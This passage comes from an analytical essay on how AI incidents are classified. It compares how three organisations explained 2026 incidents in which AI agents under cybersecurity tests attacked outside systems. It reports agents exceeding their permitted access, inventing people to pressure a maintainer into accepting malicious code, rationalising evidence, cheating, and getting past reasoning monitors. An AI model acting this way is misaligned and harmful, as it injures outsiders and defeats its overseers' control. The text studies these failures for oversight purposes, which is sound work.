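Paeth and colleagues describe these problems through examples and don't count them, so a regulator can't use their study to estimate what share of incidents have an unknown cause. They conclude that a law requiring companies to report would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. GMF handles this uncertainty by having annotators (the people who classify incidents) record the text they relied on, their reasoning, and whether each cause is known or only potential, so that later readers can upgrade or withdraw a cause as evidence arrives.

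### Testing whether people use the terms alike

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, can measure how well reviewers agree on an incident's cause as well as on what counts as an incident. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 reports and decide whether the main cause was the model's behavior or something in the system around it, such as a missing filter. Each reviewer chooses each answer 50 times, and they agree on 70 cases.

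Chance alone would produce about 50 agreements, so kappa is

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A sample of 100 reports gives only a rough estimate, and the true kappa could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6.

Most incidents have several causes, so a better test of agreement among reviewers would use a separate yes-or-no question for each possible cause. Reviewers might agree almost perfectly on whether a filter was missing but hardly at all on whether a model behaved recklessly. The people drafting a common vocabulary would then know which terms to clarify.

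Published results from aviation are mixed. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, who developed the four-level scheme, reported in 2001 a kappa of about 0.7 for classifying the human causes of American commercial accidents. In 2010, Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested an Australian military version with air traffic control staff and found low agreement even on the broad categories, which suggests that a scheme that works for its developers may fail in ordinary use.

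Paeth and colleagues report that CSET reduced disagreement between annotators of AI incidents by revising its definitions, examples and procedures, but could not eliminate it. They don't report a kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of cooperating AI agents into 14 types, and reports a kappa of 0.88 for its human annotators.

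Those annotators had complete records of what the agents had done, and they had refined the definitions together. People who classify public incidents usually have only a few news articles. The result suggests that people can agree closely on why an AI system failed if they have the full record and share definitions. However, the failures were mostly botched tasks, which are easier to describe than a model's motives.

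A high kappa also doesn't prove that the answer is right. Two reviewers who took the same training course may make the same mistake.

### Three organizations explain similar incidents

In the summer of 2026, three organizations had to explain why AI agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

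Anthropic was the first of the three to publish a detailed explanation. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) traces the problem to a misunderstanding with the company that had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.) Anthropic also wrote that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have exposed the error sooner.

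Five days later, AISI's *Incident Report* gave a different mix of causes. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this choice quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran. Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to complete within the rules. The agents also pursued their goal persistently, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's longer technical report lists five possible contributing factors.

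AISI had tested several models on the same challenge, so its figures are more informative than a single incident. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If both models had been equally prone to such behavior, the probability of Sol having at most one of the ten bad runs would have been less than 2%. Open internet access therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

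In late August, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings.

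The 93% figure is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks contributed, but it doesn't show that they were the root cause. Agents also worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work by itself raised the chance of misbehavior. At AISI, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI's word "unexpected" is also open to dispute. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarizes the same document but begins with the signals that staff missed. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response did not recognize the importance of the messages at the time. A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly call this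 failure to pass on a warning the root cause, and an investigator reasonably could.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two failures of the models themselves: they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July judgment. It called the configuration error the "proximate cause", which is close in meaning to "trigger", and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

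The change came mostly from new experiments on the old records. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it generally went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that the model had acted on a false belief.

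An older model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. The same trigger exposed different weaknesses in the two models, and a single entry under "misconfiguration" would hide that difference, which is what a developer most needs to know.

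Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's behavior in its training and found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of the model and released the one whose training left out exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal range, and employees found it more pleasant to use. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

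In a later comparison, a version trained with more such exercises scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). This is better causal evidence than most incident reports contain, because both versions came from the same partly trained model. But the scores come from simulations and don't show that the exercises would have prevented the real incident.

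The main explanations fall into four categories:

| Account | Test setup | Monitoring | Model's behavior | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | An error left the internet open | Nobody watched the tests live | Mostly a false belief | Not examined as a cause |
| AISI, August | Open internet by choice, some faulty instructions | Unsuited to live tests | Persistence | Not named |
| OpenAI, August | Isolation failed, some tasks had no known solution | Staff missed early signals | Persistence, cheating, unofficial messages | Rewarded some of the behavior |
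| Anthropic, September | The "proximate cause" | Testing before release gave no warning | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Omitted exercises probably contributed |

In October, AISI (2026) also added an alignment failure to the causes it had named in August. Both organizations first named causes in the setup, which they could inspect in days, and then, after weeks of experiments, causes in the model's behavior. A law that requires an explanation within 72 hours or 15 days will mostly produce explanations about the setup.

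### Which remedies followed

All three organizations tightened internet access during tests and added monitoring that can stop a running test. Anthropic and AISI also decided to check that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI named impossible tasks as a cause, but its four-part plan, which covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, does not include checking that tasks are solvable. An auditor could find such gaps by checking whether each cause in a company's report has a remedy.

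OpenAI's new rule on alerts addresses the cause of its missed warning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Without the rule, more monitoring might have achieved little, since the June alert reached people who decided to let the test continue.

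That monitoring relies partly on reading the models' written reasoning. Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents and found that it would probably have missed the worst one, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. OpenAI's models openly described their cheating in their reasoning, while Mythos 5 had explained the problem away, so the same remedy can suit one incident and fail in another.

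Clearer instructions are an easier remedy. Anthropic now wants every test to include direct orders about what the model may and may not do, rather than a description of its environment. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. That suggests the setup mattered a great deal, even if the models also had faults.

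Changes to a model's training are the hardest remedies to check. An engineer can verify in minutes that a computer has no internet connection, but there is no equally direct way to verify that a model has become less reckless. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The lower rates might reflect better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests.

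Anthropic and AISI studied AISI's incident separately and published on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed on whether the newer models had improved because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the remedy may not work outside a test.

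### Words, withheld facts or immature science

Some of the differences between these accounts are in wording. Anthropic wrote of "motivated reasoning" in August and "biased reasoning" in September, apparently for the same behavior. It calls a model "reckless" when it keeps trying to solve its task despite possible harm. OpenAI and AISI call similar conduct "persistent," which, unlike "reckless," does not suggest a fault and can even be a compliment.

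Whether a company accepts responsibility can also depend on wording. In August, Anthropic called its incidents "a failure of operational security" but also wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", because the incidents had occurred in a partner's environment. Both statements can be true only if internal security doesn't include supervising partners. A standard definition of internal security would settle whether it does. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many related terms, such as hazard, failure mode and security incident, according to McGregor.

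Yet readers can translate most of these terms fairly easily, as the table of explanations suggests. Withheld facts are a bigger obstacle for outsiders. People who classify incidents for public databases can't see the logs or training records, and they can't find out from a glossary which version of a model was running.

Inside the companies, the main obstacle seems to be the science. In July, Anthropic had the transcripts, the model and its own vocabulary, but still reached a conclusion that it withdrew six weeks later. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. Better record-keeping cannot settle whether to call that a false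 belief, an excuse or something else.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would give pairs of reviewers the same incidents and vary whether the reviewers use their own terms or shared definitions, and whether they see a public summary or the full record.

- If shared definitions raised kappa from 0.4 to 0.7, wording would be the main problem.
- If the full record produced that rise, the problem would be withheld facts.
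- If kappa stayed near 0.4 with both, either the definitions would be poor or nobody would yet know how to tell the causes apart.

Reliably detecting a rise of 0.2 could take more than 300 incidents for each combination, and few outsiders have the full record of even one incident. A regulator that receives confidential reports could start with a smaller trial. The trial could also include simulated incidents in which researchers had planted the cause, to check whether the reviewers were right as well as whether they agreed.

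If an incident is hard to explain because the science is not well understood, the next step is to change one suspected cause at a time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and the model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the company's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, did this. The experiment shows that bad training can produce such an attack, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved in the real incidents.

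Until such experiments establish the causes of more incidents, companies could use GMF's labels to mark each cause they publish as known or potential. In Anthropic's July account, the open internet connection would have been a known cause and the models' false belief a potential one. Readers would then have known from the start which part of the explanation might change, and the September revision would have looked less like a retraction.
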